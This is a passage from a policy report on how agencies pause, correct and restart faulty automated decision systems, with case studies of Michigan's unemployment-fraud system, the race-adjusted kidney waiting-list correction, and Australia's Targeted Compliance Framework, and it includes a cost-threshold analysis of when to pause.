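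Appeals would have corrected little of this. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that people had resolved on appeal, about 7% of the combined total of these and the cases it reviewed. The other 93% stood until the agency reopened them. Together, the cases involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

The state was slow to pay refunds. By January 2017, 17 months after the automatic decisions stopped, it had repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people. That August it was still refunding a total of $20.8 million, and it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Many people were owed no refund because the state had never collected the penalty. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) described one batch of reversals in which only 13% led to a refund,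 while the rest cancelled a debt and an accusation.

Compensation took much longer than refunds. People who had lost money sued in 2015, and the state spent years disputing their right to do so. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the lawsuit could cover only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. That excluded everyone who had started paying during the system's first 17 months. In 2022 the court ruled that the remaining plaintiffs could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

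A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said each would get back more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation. An agency could avoid part of this delay by agreeing, when it stops a system, not to rely on filing deadlines against the people affected.

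### The kidney waiting list

Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999, widely used versions raised the result for Black patients, at first by 21%. Adults could start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate fell to 20 or below, or when they began regular dialysis. With a 21% increase, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 16.5 before the reported figure reached 20. Starting later meant getting a kidney later, because waiting time largely determines who is offered one.

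The transplant network's ban on the race adjustment in July 2022 applied only to new calculations. In December its board approved a correction for people already waiting. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, describes how it works:

1. The hospital searches a Black patient's records for an old test where the estimate was above 20 with the adjustment and 20 or below without it.
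2. It sends the network proof, either a laboratory report showing both figures or a report with the first figure and a new calculation of the second.
3. The network moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test, even if the patient had not yet joined the list.

A patient whose estimate was 22 with the adjustment and 19 without it gets the credit, but a patient whose estimates were 14 and 11 does not, because both were low enough to qualify.

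The network decided against giving every affected patient the same credit because the time people had lost varied so much, although a flat credit would have been quicker and would not have required old records. It had first planned to let hospitals choose whether to take part, to spare them the work, but made the review compulsory after the public consultation. Otherwise a patient's credit would have depended on which hospital had listed them.

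Hospitals had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to notify every kidney patient before the review, tell them the result afterwards, and confirm in writing that they had finished. The committees behind the policy considered asking for a full list of who did and did not qualify, which would have made mistakes easier to find. They decided against it because collecting more data would have required another consultation and delayed the credits.

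By June 2025, more than 21,000 patients had received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). But fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some of the rest had never lost time, for instance because nobody had diagnosed their disease until their kidneys failed. Others had probably lost time but could not prove it.

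Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for the credit at one Chicago hospital. About 40% gained time, from one month to 21 years. Another 38% got nothing because the hospital could not find a suitable test result. By the time the hospital reviewed their cases, nine patients had died and 26 had come off the list. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics had erased old results calculated with the discredited race adjustment, although patients needed those results as proof.

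Missing records can reproduce the unfairness that a correction is meant to remove. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that the share of patients who received credit varied between hospitals. It includes the transplant researcher Jesse Schold's suggestion that people with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. When an operator has lost the records, it could accept weaker proof or estimate each person's loss from similar cases. Both methods would credit some people with too much time, which is a serious objection when other patients are waiting for the same kidneys.

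### Corrections that take from other people

A benefits agency can repay one claimant without taking money from another, but moving one patient up a kidney waiting list moves others down, including people who did nothing wrong and may not know that the old formula had helped them.

After the policy began, the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm patients of other races.

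That conclusion is reasonable for group averages, but the loss to other patients may have been too small to detect. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If each extra transplant had gone to a Black patient instead of someone else, the rate among the remaining 70% would have fallen by only about 2.3 per 1,000 listings (5.3 × 30 / 70). ConsultantLive notes that the overall transplant rate was also rising slightly, which could have hidden a loss of that size. Some individual patients probably waited longer than they otherwise would have.

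The main argument for the correction is that these patients lost only an advantage that the biased formula had given them, while leaving the list alone would have left Black patients at a disadvantage because of the error. The main argument against it is that people plan around their place in a queue, and a very ill patient cannot make up for a missed kidney. This objection is stronger against taking back what someone has already received than against changing future priority. The network changed only future priority, and nobody had to give up a transplant.

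To be fair to other patients, the correction must also credit patients with no more waiting time than they lost because of the formula. The committees disagreed about patients who had qualified through dialysis. Some members wanted to exclude them because late referral to a specialist delays patients of every race, so crediting only Black patients for it would be unfair. Others replied that the formula could cause a late referral. They compromised by including dialysis patients only if the race adjustment had raised an old test result above the threshold of 20.

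An operator can sometimes avoid the conflict by creating more places, as English universities did after the 2020 grading reversal. If it cannot, it should act quickly, because people may become unable to use the priority they are owed. In a lawsuit described by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, a man entitled to four years' credit said three hospitals had removed him from their lists because he had become too ill for a transplant.

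### Paying people automatically or inviting claims

Most people who must file a claim to get compensation never do. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, examined 149 class action settlements, most of which required people to file a claim. The median claim rate among people who received a notice directly was 9%. The average, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4%.

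When a company's records show whom it owes and how much, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends the money without asking for a claim. The FTC reports that in the 17 such cases where it completed a first round of payments in 2024, an average of 81% of people accepted the money. When people have to apply, generally 5% to 50% of them respond.

If an agency wrongly stopped benefits for 3,000 people, those rates mean that about 2,430 would receive the money if it were paid automatically. If they had to file a claim instead, about 270 would do so at the median rate for class actions. The real gap might be smaller, because someone who has lost months of income has more reason to fill in a form than a customer owed a small refund. However, the FTC's study found no clear link between the amount on offer and the claim rate.

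The form of the notice has some effect on how many people get paid, but far less than sending the money without requiring a claim. About 10% of people who were mailed a packet with a claim form filed a claim, compared with 6% for postcards and 3% for email. Postcards with a detachable form did about as well as the packets. Notices that described the payment prominently and in plain English also had higher claim rates. In a separate online test of emailed notices, only about 40% of people understood what they had to do to get a refund.

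Automatic payment is harder when an agency has old contact details. The FTC checks addresses against the postal service's change-of-address records before mailing checks, looks for a newer address if a check goes uncashed, and sometimes switches to electronic payment. For one group of delivery drivers, electronic payment raised the share of people paid from 90.3% to 92.3%. In the refund programs it closed in 2024, the FTC spent an average of $5.79 per person to return $127.58.

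People still need to claim for losses that the operator's records do not show, such as an eviction. It is usually best to pay the known amount automatically and let people claim more, perhaps through a separate scheme like Australia's for jobseekers. Michigan could have done this for the people covered by the MiDAS settlement. A mediator had already used the state's records to calculate how much money the state had seized and refunded, but people still had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023).

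The state repeated this approach in a later $55 million settlement. According to Michigan Public (2024), anyone who received a notice in the mail was eligible but still had to file a claim to be paid. Requiring claims from people the state has already identified mainly reduces the number it pays, unless the form asks for information the state lacks.

### Money paid while the system was under review

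Under an interim measure, an agency can also end up paying people who turn out not to qualify. Suppose a court orders an agency to keep paying 3,000 people $500 a month, and six months later reviewers find the software sound. The agency has then spent up to $9 million that it would otherwise have kept.

Whether it can recover the money depends on the program's rules and the order's wording. After a federal injunction, recovery usually also depends on the size of the plaintiffs' bond. A judge or regulator can prevent a second dispute by deciding whether the money can be recovered when imposing the measure, and the people receiving the money should know the answer before they spend it.

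A sound system still makes some mistakes. If 5% of its decisions to stop payments were wrong, 150 of the 3,000 people were entitled to everything they received. The agency would therefore have to decide each case again before demanding repayment, whether the system passed or failed the review.

Full recovery protects the public budget and treats people whose payments stopped on time the same as people who were paid for six more months. But most recipients will have spent the money on food and rent, and a demand for $3,000 could do them more harm than the original cut would have. The risk of such a demand may also lead people to refuse payments they are entitled to. A reasonable default would be to waive repayment unless the person knowingly gave false information, and to set a deadline for any demand.

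Repayment waivers are already common in unemployment insurance. California's appeals board regularly decides that people do not have to repay benefits they were not eligible for, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Major Settlement to Improve EDD's Broken Notification System for Unemployment Benefits*. Michigan had issued more than 62,000 overpayment waivers by October 2022. Collecting before an appeal is decided can also be expensive. Michigan's $55 million settlement covers people from whom the state collected money while their protest or appeal was pending, according to Top Class Actions.

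An agency that expects to waive repayment should include the payments in C, the monthly cost of a false alarm in the threshold formula, when it first decides whether to pause the system. If it expects to recover some of the money, it should still include the cost of collection and the hardship to those who repay.

Some interim benefits cannot be returned. A patient who receives a kidney because of a provisional credit will keep it even if the credit proves mistaken. When a benefit is scarce and permanent, the operator should check each person's records before granting it, even if that takes longer than restoring a monthly payment.

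## Ending the measure

Whoever imposes an interim measure should decide at the outset how it will end and put the conditions in writing. Later, an operator that wants its system back will argue that almost any repair is enough, while officials who fear blame for a second failure will keep asking for more tests. Written conditions make it easier for outsiders to see when someone has given in to either pressure, though they don't remove the pressures themselves.

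### What to write down at the start

Suppose a benefits agency has paused its software's power to stop payments because the software ignored people's circumstances. The terms of the pause might include:

- Condition: a caseworker considers each person's circumstances before a payment stops, and auditors are confident that fewer than 1% of stops are wrong.
- Review date: the agency publishes its progress every 60 days.
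- Expiry: the pause ends after 180 days unless an outside body renews it with written reasons.
- Test on past cases: the repaired software reprocesses the cases it got wrong and a random sample of the others.
- Test on live cases: the software recommends stops, and auditors check each one before it takes effect.
- Stages: one region or one kind of decision returns first.
- Signature: a named official from outside the unit that runs the software approves each stage.

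Reprocessing old cases is a quick way to check whether the known fault is gone. But if programmers used those cases to repair the software, they may have fixed little else, so the agency also needs the live test. If auditors check 300 stops and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because software with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 stops only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

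At 100 stops a week, that takes three weeks. If the agency cautiously let the software handle only 5% of the stops, it would take 60 weeks. Checking every stop before it takes effect is faster and safer, though it needs more staff.

Regulators disagree about how long a repaired system should run well before they close the matter. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) says that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, must close a finding once the bank has made a repair and validated that it works, without demanding a further period of good performance. This rule protects banks from endless supervision, but it would suit decision systems less well, because many wrongful refusals are discovered only on appeal, months after the repair.

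### How sure to be before lifting a pause

An agency can also use the threshold formula to decide when to lift a pause. In the earlier agency example, a fault does $600,000 of harm a month (H), an unnecessary pause costs $200,000 a month (C), and switching to the fallback and back costs $300,000 (K). Suppose the pause is already in place and one more month of testing will settle whether the software is sound.

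Lifting the pause now saves C if the software is sound. If it is faulty, the agency causes a month of harm and then has to pay for a second switch. Lifting now is therefore better only if

(1 − p) × C > p × (H + K)

which means that p, the probability of a fault, must be below C / (C + H + K), or about 18%. The same agency needed a probability above 45% to start a pause before a one-month test. Anywhere between those figures, it should leave things as they are until the test ends, whether the software is on or off. The gap exists because switching is expensive. With no switching cost, both thresholds would be 25%.

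This reasoning applies only if somebody is running the test. Otherwise, waiting costs money every month and produces no information, which is the main practical reason to set a review date.

### Three ways for an order to end

Under the US Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, a preliminary injunction about prison conditions expires after 90 days unless the judge makes the required findings and makes the order final. Prisoners who still need protection must ask for a new injunction. In one case, a judge renewed such an injunction for the eighth time in 2026. If each order ran its full term, the protection had lasted almost two years by then.

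In that case, the prisoners' lawyers had to justify the measure every three months because of the expiry date, though the date did not end the measure. If they had missed a deadline, the protection would have lapsed even if nothing in the prison had changed.

A 2025 order on Medicaid data gave the government a clear way to end it, by correcting a specific defect. The US health department had begun sharing Medicaid records with immigration authorities without properly explaining the change of policy. A federal judge in California blocked the sharing of the plaintiff states' data until 14 days after the agencies completed a properly reasoned decision, which gave the states time to challenge the new reasoning. But an agency can meet such a condition by making the same decision with better reasons, so the condition would not be enough for software that gets cases wrong.

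Most preliminary injunctions have no fixed end date. Under the Idaho injunction, people kept their home care through years of litigation without having to renew the order.

| Design | What ends the measure | Who has to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day expiry | The date | The people it protects, to keep it | Protection lapses while the fault remains |
| Lapse on a condition | A completed repair | The operator, to end it | The operator meets the wording without removing the harm |
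| Open-ended order | A new ruling or the end of the case | Whoever wants it lifted | The measure outlives the reason for it |

Automatic expiry is most useful when an official has acted alone and without a hearing, as a European data protection authority can for three months. It is a poor choice for a benefits system if the people affected have no lawyer to ask for a renewal. In that case, it would be better to let the measure lapse when the operator meets the condition, and to require the operator to report on a fixed date if it has not met it by then.

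### Permanent pauses and premature returns

A pause can become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Staff get used to the fallback, the programmers leave, and the software becomes outdated as the rules change. Austria's employment service deleted its project's data long before it won in court, and Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service. A measure may also stay in place after the repair is complete. The FDA, for example, has been slow to close device recalls.

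Returning a system to service too early exposes people to the same fault again, or to a new one introduced by the repair. Waymo's cars reportedly kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

If a system restarts too early, the people it harms may not know that it is running again. So if its decisions mainly take things away from people, the pause should continue when the evidence is unclear. For a system that mainly helps people, such as one that finds tumours doctors would miss, a long pause may do more harm than restarting it early with close monitoring.

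### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how hard it can be to end a pause after a poor start. Since July 2018, the framework has penalized jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments and job applications. Private employment companies, known as providers, record most of the failures. After five recorded failures and an assessment, a person can enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

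The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework with largely automated software. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, decides whether a person in the Penalty Zone had a reasonable excuse.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment at the third failure if the person had no such excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no excuse. The officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate either.

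The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake partly to a misunderstanding inside DEWR. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team knew that the new wording did not support automated decisions.

Over the next 27 months, the system unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments, some of them twice. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

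### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned it about the cancellations. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the problem and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

The Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but found that it should have acted quickly once it had the draft. The threshold formula supports an earlier pause. The system was making about 37 of these cancellations a month, and DEWR later repaid people an average of A$1,445 each. Even if every cancellation had been lawful, a pause would have cost only about A$53,000 a month in payments, though it might also have affected jobseekers' attendance.

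If DEWR had given the loss to jobseekers, who live below the poverty line, three times the weight of the cost to the budget, a 25% chance that the lawyers were right would have been enough to justify a pause, ignoring switching costs. Assuming the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 happened during the ten months, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

DEWR made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations. It briefed the Ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organizations, on 27 November 2024. Two days later, ACOSS wrote to the employment minister about the possible illegality (ACOSS, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework Payment*, 2024). As a result of the delay, people whose payments the system had wrongly cancelled lost almost five months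 in which they could have looked for evidence or advice.

### What the first pause left out

The July 2024 pause stopped one kind of cancellation. The same amendment had also given officials discretion over whether to *reduce* payments for repeated failures, but DEWR did not pause those reductions until eight months later. It stopped other decisions one by one:

| Decision | Paused | Position after October 2026 |
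|---|---|---|
| Cancel for repeated failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancel for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancel or withhold payments after a person quits a job or loses it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Reduce for repeated failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspend for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
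| Cancel for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |

The reconnection rule caused the clearest gap. When a provider or the software suspends a payment, the person has four weeks to get back in touch or meet the missed requirement. If they do neither, DEWR can cancel the payment under section 42AM of the social security law. The Ombudsman found that 45 people's payments were automatically cancelled under this section after the July pause, when they should not have been.

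DEWR paused section 42AM that September, after it found another fault while changing the software. The system had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less than the law allowed. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* dates the problem to December 2020.

The 45 people are probably a small share of those the section affected. Welfare groups say that DEWR cancelled more than 80,000 payments under it in a single year before the pause (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully*).

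Before announcing a pause, an operator should list every rule and software function that can cause the harm the pause is meant to prevent. It can then look for actual cases of that harm to check whether the list missed anything. In this case, a weekly search for everyone whose payment had ended, on any legal ground, could have revealed the 45 cases early.

### The suspensions that continued

DEWR never paused most payment suspensions. ACOSS (2025) counted 1 million in a year. According to the Antipoverty Centre, providers issued 618,000 suspension notices in July to September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous three months. These are counts of decisions and notices, so one person may appear many times.

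The Antipoverty Centre argued in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that stopping cancellations but not suspensions could leave people suspended indefinitely. Suspension is milder in that a person who reconnects is paid the missed money in full. But that money comes too late for rent due during the suspension, and someone too ill to reconnect may see little difference between the two penalties.

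The suspensions also relied on the system that reviewers were criticizing. ACOSS quoted the consultancy Deloitte as finding that the software applied them automatically "without sufficient safeguards". In the Penalty Zone, the Ombudsman recommended giving people five days to respond before an automatic suspension. DEWR could have adopted that limit in July 2024 and kept suspensions for people who did not respond.

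### Checking that the pause held

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was applying the pause manually, so the pause presumably depended on staff identifying each case. Other parts of the process carried on. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that their next failure might lead to cancellation. DEWR did not publish revised guidelines for providers until June 2025.

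In October 2025, 15 months after the first pause began, DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* included stronger checks that the pauses were "being upheld" in its list of urgent tasks.

DEWR says it paused cancellations under section 42AM in September 2024, but people can seek compensation for those made up to 31 December 2025. The later date is unexplained. It may be a safety margin, or some cancellations may have been made during the pause. DEWR could settle this by publishing monthly cancellation numbers for each section over that period.

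### The reviews

Deloitte completed its review of the software in June 2025 and found the system increasingly unstable. It could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The software's history supports that judgement. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but DEWR did not release a fix until August 2023. The fixes for this error and a similar one then caused a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people.

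After media reports, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references in its review were wrong, and DEWR released a corrected version. The Ombudsman found many of the same problems as the review, so the main finding does not depend on Deloitte alone. Citation errors would matter more in a review used to end a pause, because people would lose protection if its conclusions were unsound.

The Ombudsman's first report, in August 2025, recommended that DEWR keep the original cancellations paused until it had corrected the errors and had processes to ensure lawful decisions. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted every recommendation.

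His second report, that December, looked at what happened before a cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and overturned 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker. Over three months in 2024, the agency found that 51% of the people it assessed for entry to the zone could not meet the requirements their providers had set. An official who properly considers each cancellation may catch some of these mistakes, but only if the provider's records are complete. The Ombudsman found they often contained too little information.

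### Compensation

DEWR first contacted the 964 people about compensation in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those who, in its view, would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion properly. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of about A$873,000.

The Ombudsman called this approach unfair and unreasonable. People who disagreed with DEWR, or had further losses such as penalties for missed bills, had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier. DEWR had not told them in its letters when or why the cancellation happened.

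In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people affected by the other faulty cancellations to claim, though an invitation does not guarantee payment. The legal network Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. If they responded at 9%, the median rate for American class actions, fewer than 28,000 would claim.

DEWR argued in an October 2025 statement that many people who failed to reconnect may have lost nothing, because a large majority reported being employed three months later. This is a good reason not to assume that all 310,000 suffered a loss, but some of those who found jobs may still have spent several weeks without income. To measure any loss, DEWR would need to compare the date each person's payment ended with the date they began earning.

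### The return in October 2026

In August, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, gave almost three months' notice that reconnection cancellations and work-refusal suspensions would resume on 26 October if the software passed its tests (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He said DEWR was restoring the system because it has a responsibility to operate within the law as enacted by Parliament. The department also pointed to "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training, according to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*.

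DEWR corrected the dates and notices, and made staff training compulsory before providers could use the penalty functions. Before suspending a payment, providers must now also declare that they are satisfied the person refused suitable work. DEWR removed all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions before restarting, which was a sensible precaution because nobody would lose a payment over a failure recorded before the repairs.

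The remaining decisions need more human involvement, and DEWR expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. If they do, the first pause will have lasted longer than the unlawful practice it stopped. Shepparton News reported that Duggan told a Senate committee the timetable was long because this work is more complex. The government has announced A$44 million for repairs and other changes, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

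The return was gradual in legal terms but not in the number of cancellations involved. The original pause covered about 37 cancellations a month, while the reconnection rule had produced more than 6,600 a month in the year that welfare groups cite. DEWR could have limited the first stage to one region and had staff check every proposed cancellation there. DEWR also restarted without the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions that the 2022 amendments required, and was still considering comments on a draft after the return.

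### The demand to end the system

Five organizations on DEWR's reference group, including ACOSS and the Antipoverty Centre, opposed the return. They said that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its phone line for help with penalties. They called on the government to remove the whole framework, including suspensions, and to give everyone affected by unlawful decisions full back pay and compensation.

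Their main objection is that the penalties push people deeper into poverty without helping them find work. Repairing the software would not resolve this objection, and neither does DEWR's argument about lawful operation, because a lawful cancellation can also leave someone unable to pay rent. The government and Parliament decide whether the penalties should exist, and evidence on whether the penalties help people find jobs would be more relevant to that decision than another software test.

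The complaint about phone lines is easier to check. A person has five business days to prevent a suspension and then four weeks to prevent a cancellation. DEWR could compare its call records with its cancellations and hold back any case where the person had tried to get through.

DEWR could also commit to a new pause if the faults return. In August 2026, it promised on its website that the secretary would stop decisions "immediately" if he had reasonable concerns about their lawfulness. In the version published after the restart, the department says only that it will work to change its processes and systems. If reconnection cancellations return to their earlier rate, about 67,000 would occur during another ten-month delay.
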